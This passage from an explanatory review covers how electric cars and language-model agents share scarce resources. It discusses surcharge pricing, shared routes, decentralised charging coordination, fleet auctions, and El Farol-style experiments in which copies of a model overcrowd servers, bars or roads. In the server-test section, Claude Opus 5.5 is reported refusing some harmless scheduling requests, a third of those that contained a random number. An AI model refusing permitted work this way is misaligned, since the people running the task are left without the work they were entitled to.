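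The surcharge removes the sudden jump in demand. In this example, a small change in the base price changes the car's charging speed only slightly, so the company can adjust prices without shifting the whole load to another hour. Identical cars are no longer a problem, because each spreads its charging over the night. Arthur's bar-goers couldn't do this, because each had to either go to the bar or stay home.

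The grid manager doesn't know when drivers need their cars, so it sets surcharges, observes total demand and adjusts the surcharges. In one simulation, demand came acceptably close to the target after 21 adjustments. The cars planned a week at a time, so if each adjustment took a week, the process would take about five months. The published rule compares only demand summed over the whole period with the target. A night peak and an even load can have the same sum, so the program presumably compared demand with the target hour by hour.

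Valogianni and colleagues report that the surcharge cut peak demand by 15% compared with hourly prices and by 17% compared with real charging habits. Peak demand with the surcharge was still 36% higher than without any cars. If the households' own peak is 100, the peak works out to about 164 with real charging habits, 160 with hourly prices and 136 with the surcharge. Hourly prices therefore barely lowered the peak and mainly moved it from evening to night.

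The surcharge may have been unrealistically high. Valogianni and colleagues set it to 1 per kilowatt without giving a unit. If it is in euros, like their retail prices, a car charging at 3 kilowatts would pay more than €3 per kilowatt-hour.

A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Electric Vehicle Charging Coordination* (Valogianni, Ketter and colleagues, 2019), lets drivers ask for more charge than their planned trips require, in case of unexpected journeys. Each car's software offers its owner plans that trade cost against battery level. The peak was higher when drivers wanted more charge by their deadline, so pricing can spread out anxious drivers' demand but doesn't remove it.

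### What shared plans are worth in Berlin

Prices suit cars that can wait until later in the night to charge. A driver who needs a station now has to know which ones are free, and other drivers nearby may be heading for the same one. In *Coordinated Charging Station Search in Stochastic Environments*, Guillet and Schiffer (2022) measured how much drivers gain by sharing information.

Guillet and Schiffer simulated between two and ten drivers in Berlin, using real charging station locations. Each driver had five minutes to find a free station within one or two kilometres. The drivers set off at the same moment or over a period of up to 15 minutes, from starting points that were close together or further apart. This gave 216 test cases, and they ran each one 100 times with few free stations (25% on average) and 100 times with many (60%). Drivers couldn't wait at an occupied station, and each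 took the first free one they reached.

Sharing plans can help more drivers find a socket. Suppose two drivers leave together, each with time for only one stop, and each of two nearby stations has a 0.6 probability of being free. If both drivers go to the nearer station, an average of 0.6 drivers find a socket. If the second driver knows the first one's plan and goes to the other station, the average is 1.2.

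| What drivers share | Reduction in group cost |
|---|---|
| Occupied stations, known before setting off | 13% |
| Occupied stations, updated during the search | 18% |
| Planned routes | 26% |
| Planned routes and occupied stations | 26% |
| Everything, with a central planner choosing each stop | 28% |

Sharing planned routes worked almost as well as central planning. Reports of occupied stations helped less when drivers left within a minute of one another, because there was little to report yet. When departures were spread over 5 or 15 minutes, these reports worked about as well as shared routes or central planning.

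The cost reductions come mostly from fewer failed searches. Guillet and Schiffer add 700 minutes to the group's cost if any driver fails to find a station, while ten drivers can search for at most 50 minutes in total. Drivers who shared routes saved an average of 9% of their search time, and their chance of finding a station rose by 9 percentage points. The largest time saving, 23%, occurred with nine drivers and a search radius of one kilometre. With a radius of two kilometres, nine drivers saved only 2% of their search time, but their chance of finding a station rose by 23 percentage points.

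A driver who sets off later can also misuse shared plans by seeing where an earlier driver is going and getting there first. Guillet and Schiffer prevented this by having the software compare several good routes for each new driver and choose the one that was best for the group so far. When five drivers left together, this more than halved the difference in average cost between early and late drivers. The method assumes that drivers follow the advice, and shared plans become misleading if they don't.

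The uncoordinated drivers in the study allowed for the chance that a station was occupied, but they ignored the other drivers searching at the same time. The 26% therefore doesn't show how communication compares with silent forecasting of the kind Arthur described. Drivers who had learned that the nearest station fills up at six might recover some of the 26% without sending messages.

### Collective learning in Paris

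The Berlin method plans for each driver in turn. *DECharge*, a system that Qin, Sorici and colleagues (2025) present in *Resilient Charging Infrastructure via Decentralized Coordination of Electric Vehicles at Scale*, lets many cars revise their choices together. It divides the day into periods, and the cars that request charging in the same period coordinate as follows:

1. Each car's software lists the stations within range and scores them by distance and current queue.
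2. The cars form a communication tree in which each exchanges messages only with the cars directly above and below it.
3. Starting at the bottom, each car chooses a station, balancing its own score against long queues across the city, and passes the combined choices upwards.
4. The combined choices then travel back down, and each car approves changes below it only if they lower the overall cost.
5. After 40 rounds of this, the cars drive to the stations they have chosen.

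A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight a car gives to its own convenience. The system recommends a lower value when free sockets are scarce, but drivers may ignore the recommendation.

Qin and colleagues tested *DECharge* on 91 Paris stations with 273 sockets, half of which they closed. They took the number and timing of requests, about 180 a day, from South Korean charging records. *DECharge* cut queuing time by about 18 minutes per car compared with letting each car choose its most convenient station.

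There were enough sockets overall. Most cars needed less than an hour, so 180 cars would use only about 5% of the time available on the remaining 136 or so sockets. Queues formed because cars went to the same popular stations. This can happen when cars all see the same queue lengths, just as a shared webcam picture can cause crowding at a harbour gate. *DECharge* shows that communication can prevent this crowding, but a simpler rule that spread cars randomly among nearby stations might also have removed much of the queue.

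The benefit of coordination depended on up-to-date information. When all cars chose their stations once for the whole day, without seeing any queues, they still coordinated, but they waited about 19 minutes longer than with twelve periods. This was no better than having every car choose for itself.

Qin and colleagues also claim that *DECharge* keeps working when 99% of drivers act selfishly. But by their figures, waiting times then rise by 10 minutes, more than half of the time the system saved. They report a further surge when the last 1% become selfish, which is hard to explain because 1% of 180 cars is only about two.

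They argue that selfish drivers have a reason to cooperate because each would save about 18 minutes. But that is the average saving when everyone switches from choosing selfishly to coordinating, and it doesn't show what one driver gains by joining. If the others are already spreading out across stations, a selfish driver can take the nearest one and benefit from the shorter queue, just as a bar-goer benefits when others agree to stay home.

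The system protects privacy only partly. Cars transmit which station they have chosen and how long they need to charge, but not their location. Someone who saw these messages could often guess roughly where a car was.

### An auction for competing fleets

Companies that compete for passengers have more reason than private drivers to hide their plans. In *Coordinating Competing Electric Vehicle Fleets*, Sund, Muires and colleagues (2025) simulated two companies in Chicago, each with 500 self-driving electric cars. The companies shared 90 chargers at nine locations. At 22 kilowatts each, the chargers could fill about 950 of the 1,000 cars' 50-kilowatt-hour batteries per day.

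Without coordination, a fleet operator can see which chargers are free but not which cars its competitor has just sent there. Sund and colleagues therefore had the charging company auction reservations in advance. For each location and time, the fleets submit sealed bids, the highest bids win, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. For example, if three chargers are available and the bids are 9, 7, 6, 4 and 3, the top three win and each pays 4.

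Sund and colleagues measured the service rate, the share of ride demand that the fleets met:

| Arrangement | Service rate |
|---|---|
| Shared chargers, no coordination | 21.77% |
| Shared chargers, auction | 32.05% |
| Private chargers for each fleet, optimised use | 32.23% |

The auction raised the service rate by almost half without adding a charger. It did nearly as well as giving each company its own chargers, which the other fleet couldn't occupy.

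A fleet might still gain by bidding strategically. If it wants several chargers, one of its own losing bids can set the price for every charger it wins, so it has a reason to bid less for the last few. Sund and colleagues don't report whether such bidding would reduce the benefits, and it could matter more with only two bidders.

### When silence is enough

Drivers who decide when to charge without communicating reveal nothing about their location or plans, and their method still works if a central computer fails. But they don't know what other drivers are about to do. How much this matters depends on how easily demand can spread out and how much harm a bad guess does.

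Overnight charging at home is well suited to a rule that needs no communication between cars. Suppose 100 cars each need three hours of charging during a ten-hour night. If each car's software picks three hours at random, an average of 30 cars charge at once, and more than 40 do so in only about 1% of hours. This is the capacity-matching rule with 30 places, and it works without forecasts if the transformer can handle 40 cars.

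Random timing works less well when some hours are better for charging than others, for example because wind power is plentiful. Prices that rise with charging speed can then shift demand without creating a new peak. The cars still don't communicate, but the grid manager has to broadcast prices and measure total demand. Valogianni (2015) argues in *Agent-based Coordination Mechanisms in Smart Electricity Markets* that direct central control balances the grid more reliably but takes decisions about the battery away from its owner.

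Sharing plans makes most sense when several drivers need a station at the same time and few are free. A navigation service already receives their requests. In Berlin, a central planner improved on shared routes by only two percentage points. If drivers set off several minutes apart, the service could limit itself to sharing reports of occupied stations, which reveal less about where people are going.

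Central assignment is easiest to justify when one company owns all the cars, because it already knows their locations and battery levels and can tell them where to go. Competing companies would have to reveal their plans to a common controller, so an auction suits them better if chargers are scarce enough to be worth bidding for.

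## Language-model agents that share a limited resource

The simulated agents described so far follow rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers have recently replaced those rules with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions. Such an agent reads the attendance record, predicts the next attendance and decides whether to go, so the programmer doesn't have to supply predictors.

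### From predictors to prompts

A typical round has three steps:

1. The program writes each agent a prompt containing the rules, the recent attendance and the agent's own results.
2. The agent's model returns a choice, usually with a short reason.
3. The program counts the choices, works out the payoffs and adds the results to the next prompts.

Most of these groups consist of copies of one model. Copies that receive the same prompt have the same probability of going, much like Arthur's agents when they all hold the same predictors. The copies can still make different choices, because a language model picks its words partly at random. But if a model answers "go" 98% of the time, almost every copy will go.

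Copies of a language model can overload a shared resource in two ways. Each copy may use it too often, which makes average demand too high, or the copies may tend to use it at the same times, which makes demand vary more even if the average is right. The overload rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

### Twenty agents around a bar

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares with a bar at its centre. All the agents ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square, send a message to others within five squares and write itself a short memory. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 agents were inside, and only the agents inside received this information.

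The prompt set no goal and no payoffs, but most agents headed for the bar anyway, often gathering outside first and inviting others to join them. When Takata and colleagues changed "bar" to "library", the agents went in separately. Their tendency to gather evidently came from what the model had learned about bars.

In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. Takata and colleagues compare this to people accepting a result that is good enough. However, the agents had no payoff to lose by staying in an uncomfortable bar, so there is no equilibrium to compare their attendance with. The agents could also see that the bar was crowded and leave, which Arthur's agents can't do.

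Agents inside the bar stayed put in 76.5% of steps when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded, so they responded to crowding. Agents outside stayed put in 39.0% of steps when it was comfortable and 81.2% when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for room, which is less convincing because agents outside couldn't exchange messages with those inside and could learn of the crowd only from agents who had left. The bar also filled late, when many of the agents still outside had probably settled into waiting groups.

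One agent repeatedly left the crowded bar and announced that it was making room for others. In some runs, agents began using hashtags such as "#collaboration", and fewer of them left the bar around that time. Departures began to fall a few steps before the first hashtag, so the hashtags can't have started the decline.

### Larger models and more overloads

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had agents play the repeated game without conversation. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve one or two of them. They knew the number of agents and the capacity, and they saw how many requests were made in each of the last five to ten rounds. An agent scored 1 if it made a request and total requests were within capacity, or if it made no request and the total exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost 1.

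The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The oldest date from early 2024 and the newest from 2025. With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. The capacity-matching rule would overload it in 31.25%.

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make a shared system less safe. This is similar to the earlier finding that bar-goers who compute more use the bar less well. They also warn that the comparison may be confounded. Their 43 runs varied the number of agents, the capacity, the model size, the personality prompts and the source of randomness all at once. They give no confidence intervals for the two rates.

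### What those payoffs reward

Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own payoffs, then compared them with a rule that those payoffs don't reward. Suppose each of an agent's three rivals goes with probability *p*. If the agent goes, it wins when at most one rival goes. If it stays home, it wins only when all three go. The two choices are equally good when

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³,

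which gives *p* ≈ 0.65. Mori and Johnson don't calculate this equilibrium, but it changes how their results look.

| Four agents, capacity of two | Probability of going | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-matching rule | 0.50 | 31% |
| Smaller models | 0.64 if independent and alike | 53.8% |
| Equilibrium with equal probabilities | 0.65 | 57% |
| Larger models | 0.74 if independent and alike | 72.5% |

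The smaller models come close to the equilibrium, and the larger ones overshoot it. If an agent's three rivals each toss a fair coin, as the capacity-matching rule requires, it wins half the time by going and one time in eight by staying home. An agent that follows its instructions should therefore go.

Even an overload in every round is consistent with equilibrium. If the same three agents always go, they all lose, but none of them would do better by staying home, because the other two would then have room and the one at home would lose. The fourth agent wins every round by staying away.

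The capacity-matching rule is still a sensible target for whoever runs the resource. With four agents and two places, a probability of 0.5 also produces more total wins than any other shared probability. The rise in the overload rate from 31% to 57% thus comes from agents pursuing their own payoffs, and it would occur even if they reasoned perfectly. Only the larger models' overloads above 57% could point to poor reasoning, and that excess is the part most exposed to the confounding.

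Mori and Johnson separate safety from payoff in an appendix. They show that when three agents compete for one place, total wins are highest if each agent goes with probability 0.5, which is also the equilibrium for this smaller game. At that probability, the system is overloaded half the time.

### Personalities and behaviour types

In the three-agent game, Mori and Johnson gave every agent in a group the same one- or two-sentence personality. All these groups used larger models.

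| Personality | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

The capacity-matching rule would give 26%. The prompts nearly determined some of these results. The optimists' prompt described them as expecting the bar not to be too crowded, and agents who believe that forecast should go.

The optimists, trend-followers and contrarians overloaded the resource because each of them went too often. Mori and Johnson instead blame overloads on agents that reason alike and therefore move together, but their own measure of independence doesn't support this for the four groups. That measure equals 3 when three agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 when they always match or always differ. The four groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while a control group that tossed coins scored 2.80.

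Mori and Johnson also sorted all 154 agents into three types by their behaviour.

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which the agent went | Requests that succeeded | Longest wait for a unit, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 13.1% | 35.0 |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 62.4% | 10.6 |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 10.1% | 73.5 |

The names are misleading, because Opportunistic agents go more often than Aggressive ones. Risk-averse prompts mostly produced Conservative agents, so the overload rate in the personality experiment may have been low because agents went without the resource. Mori and Johnson stress that no "Steady" agents appeared, that is, agents that went about as often as the capacity-matching rule prescribes. This is unsurprising, since the payoffs reward going more often than that.

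The types are also hard to reconcile with the headline overload rate of 72.5%. Mori and Johnson say that 19 of the 20 agents in their runs with four large models were Aggressive, a type whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. But an overload needs at least three of the four agents, so at a rate of 72.5% the average agent would have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Unless the 72.5% comes from other runs, one of these figures is wrong.

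### Diversity, learning and scarcity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used seven agents built on models small enough to run inside a device. They belong to the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families and have at most 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These agents don't reason in words. Each model sees recent attendance as a string of digits and predicts the next digit, and a program turns the prediction into a probability *f* that there will be room. The agent then goes with probability

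*df* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*),

where *d* is its disposition. An agent with *d* = 1 follows the forecast, and one with *d* = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication by adding different models, learning (which adjusts *d*) and the ability to form groups with similar agents. The simplest level had the fewest overloads when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, while the most sophisticated levels had the fewest, almost none, when it could serve more than half. Forming groups reduced overloads when places were scarce and increased them slightly when places were plentiful. With 15 agents, it cut overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 40% of the population and added 8.9 points at 67%.

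Johnson attributes the effect of groups to their size. Seven agents typically split into two opposed groups of three and one loner, so at most three moved together, whereas all seven could without groups. A program outside the models formed these groups, so the experiment doesn't show that language models form them unprompted.

Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should "run identical cheap firmware", while the same cars with five stations should use diverse models that learn. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Johnson describes the simplest level as identical language models, but its agents go with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Firmware could follow this capacity-matching rule only if it had both numbers, and Johnson assumes the devices don't have them.

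The switch at one half may also have little to do with sophistication. The dispositions start out evenly spread from 0 to 1, so if all the models made the same forecast, the agents' average probability of going would be 0.5, whatever the capacity. Seven agents tossing fair coins would overload two places 77% of the time, compared with 32% under the capacity-matching rule. With five places, the rates would be 6% and 36%. The two rules are identical when capacity is half the population, which is where Johnson's curves cross. Johnson reports that demand from the agents in groups stayed around three or four when there was plenty of room, so having few overloads also meant leaving chargers unused.

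Johnson writes that some agents "profit handsomely" from scarcity. When there was only one place, agents in groups who followed their forecasts won 84% of the time, while the system was overloaded in 92% of rounds. The payoffs are the same as Mori and Johnson's, so these agents must have won mostly by holding back, which for a car would mean hardly ever charging.

### Seeing what others did

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, decide whether to go to a bar that is crowded when seven or more attend. They told every agent the previous attendance, then added as many as 90 one-way links, each showing one agent another's past choices.

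They measured welfare as the group's total payoff over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less. Welfare fell from 192 without links to 125 when everyone could see everyone. We can use the payoffs of 10, 1 and −2 to calculate what other kinds of behaviour would have earned.

| Behaviour of the ten agents | Average payoff per round, whole group | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The same six go every time | 64 | 821 |
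| Each goes with probability 0.43, the best shared odds | 41.7 | 534 |
| Each goes with probability 0.6 | 29.3 | 375 |
| Language models without links | 15.0 | 192 |
| Equilibrium, each goes with probability 0.71 | 10 | 128 |
| Language models with all links | 9.7 | 125 |

In equilibrium the bar is crowded in 67% of rounds, and the agents earn no more than they would at home. The language models therefore did poorly for the group, but no worse than self-interested agents in equilibrium, except with all links, when they did slightly worse. That near match doesn't show that they played the equilibrium, because wide swings in attendance could produce the same total.

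In their prompt, Ilami and Heydari told the agents that going was usually the better choice, and also that the group does best with just under 70% attending. They chose this framing, which encouraged crowding, because otherwise the agents tended to stay home together.

The results also depended on which agents could observe each other. With 40 links, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a bridge, and the best gave a few agents many more links than the rest. Agents tended to avoid what the peers they observed had just done. If many agents watch the same peers, this tendency would make them change their choices at the same time. Ilami and Heydari tested only one model and don't claim that others would react the same way.

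### Nine jobs and two servers

A group can also crowd one resource while another sits idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one computing job to finish before a deadline. The larger of two servers had failed and recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable.

Agents first had to discover that the server could recover. In one test, two models made 1,152 decisions without any hint of this and never tried recovery. When given a 69-word description of how recovery works, one of them tried it 99% of the time, but only with the more detailed of two report layouts.

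The last round was the key test. Nine jobs were left, and the larger server could complete six while the smaller one could complete two. All nine agents saw proof that the larger server was working again. If seven had chosen the larger server and two the smaller, they would have completed eight jobs. With three of the five models tested, all or nearly all agents chose the larger server and completed about six. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 did the same, apart from a few refusals, while those running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose the smaller server and completed 4.88.

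This is a fairer test than the comparison with the capacity-matching rule, because crowding onto one server didn't help the agents meet their own goals. With eight others at the larger server, an agent had a two-in-three chance of a place there and was certain of one at the smaller server. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that in equilibrium each agent would choose the larger server with probability 0.81, and the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. If every agent used the best shared probability, 0.74, the group would complete 7.40.

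The agents didn't know that only nine of them were left, but telling them made no difference to one model and had mixed effects on another. The crowding did no harm when the larger server had room for everyone or when another round gave the agents that had lost out a second chance.

### Randomness from outside the model

The simplest remedy for identical reasoning is to give the copies something that differs. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains why with a game in which two players score only if they choose differently, which identical players who see the same thing can't reliably do without randomness. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), knowing that they are identical helps copies of a model when they need to match, but gives them no way to decide who should do what when they need to differ.

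Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each agent's prompt in the server test, without explaining what it was for.

| Model | Jobs completed, no number | Jobs completed, private number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.88 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.00 | 5.71 |

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing the larger server almost unanimously, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. When all nine agents in a group received the *same* number, Sol completed only 5.12 jobs, so the numbers helped because they differed between agents.

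A related experiment shows that agents can easily pick up a shared cue by accident. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four agents to get the share taking part as close as possible to one third. The prompt included an identification code of the kind computer systems attach to records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly acted as if they read the code as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of its range.

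With a different random code for each agent, this method worked about as well as independent random choices. When all four agents in a group shared a code, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Codes that began with the time of creation also failed, because they all counted as low numbers and about 94% of agents took part.

Telling the agents to choose at random and independently reduced unanimity only to 61% for Sol and 69% for Gemini. Giving each agent a private random number worked far better. In all 768 answers given with a private number, the agents took part exactly when the number was below one third, although nobody had told them to.

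Giving a model an explicit rule for using the number is safer than leaving it to find a use itself. In the server test, Sol and Haiku followed such a rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, but Luna did not reliably benefit. Mori and Johnson suggest letting a language model set the probability of going while ordinary software makes the random draw. This would also prevent the model from misreading the number.

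### Messages that reach everyone

Communication can make similar agents crowd more. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two equal roads every day. Trips take 60 minutes if the agents split evenly, but they averaged 64 minutes when a daily message named the road that had been less crowded.

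Ezaki and colleagues then added a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road. About 96% of the agents now avoided it and crowded onto the other one, where trips took about 95 minutes. A driver who switched alone would have saved 69 minutes, so this split was not an equilibrium, yet it lasted for all 100 rounds. Like the shared forecast at Arthur's bar, the warning is wrong once everyone acts on it. Unlike Arthur's agents, these agents hardly changed their response after the warning failed.

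People who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. Two other model families also shifted towards the crowded road but did not get stuck there. In groups of 20 agents, warning only five gave shorter trips than warning none or all, since the warned agents then balanced the others.

None of this shows that direct conversation is harmful. In an extra run of the grid experiment, Takata and colleagues saw groups of agents discuss the crowding and leave together, which made the bar comfortable for those who stayed. But they didn't compare the same agents with and without messages.

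Arthur's 100 agents could in principle solve the problem with one exchange of random numbers each week. Each agent would draw a number and announce it, and the 60 with the lowest numbers would go, so everyone would have an equal chance. This requires honest agents, since one that always announced a low number would always get in.

### What stronger models change

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested whether a stronger model helps. In the study, 11 agents played the minority game, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained 1 point and losers lost 1.

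| Agents with the stronger model | Their average payoff | Average payoff of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 11 | none present | −0.26 |
| 1 of 11 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 6 of 11 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 of 11 | −0.40 | none present |

If all 11 agents tossed coins, each would average −0.25, so the weaker model did about as well as chance and a group made up entirely of the stronger model did worse. Agents with the stronger model did move together here, with a pairwise correlation between 0.16 and 0.25, while the correlation for the weaker model was close to zero.

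This could happen even if the stronger agents understood the game no better than the others, because six agents who share any rule will usually form the majority and lose. Chong and colleagues used only one to three runs per setting, and the small advantage of a lone stronger agent could have been due to chance. Giving the six stronger agents private random numbers made their choices less alike, but they still earned less than the others.

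The experiments with older or smaller models can't show what current ones would do, since GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5 all date from 2024 and GPT-2 from 2019. The server test is better evidence because it included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Both were set to reason before answering, and copies of each still crowded onto one server. The problem therefore persisted in much stronger models in October 2026, at least when identical agents made a single choice without seeing what the others chose.

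It doesn't show how such models would do over hundreds of rounds, when they could notice the crowding and change their approach. The agents in the server test also had to answer with only a choice. An agent that can run code could draw its own random number, and agents that can send messages could agree on a rota before the first round.
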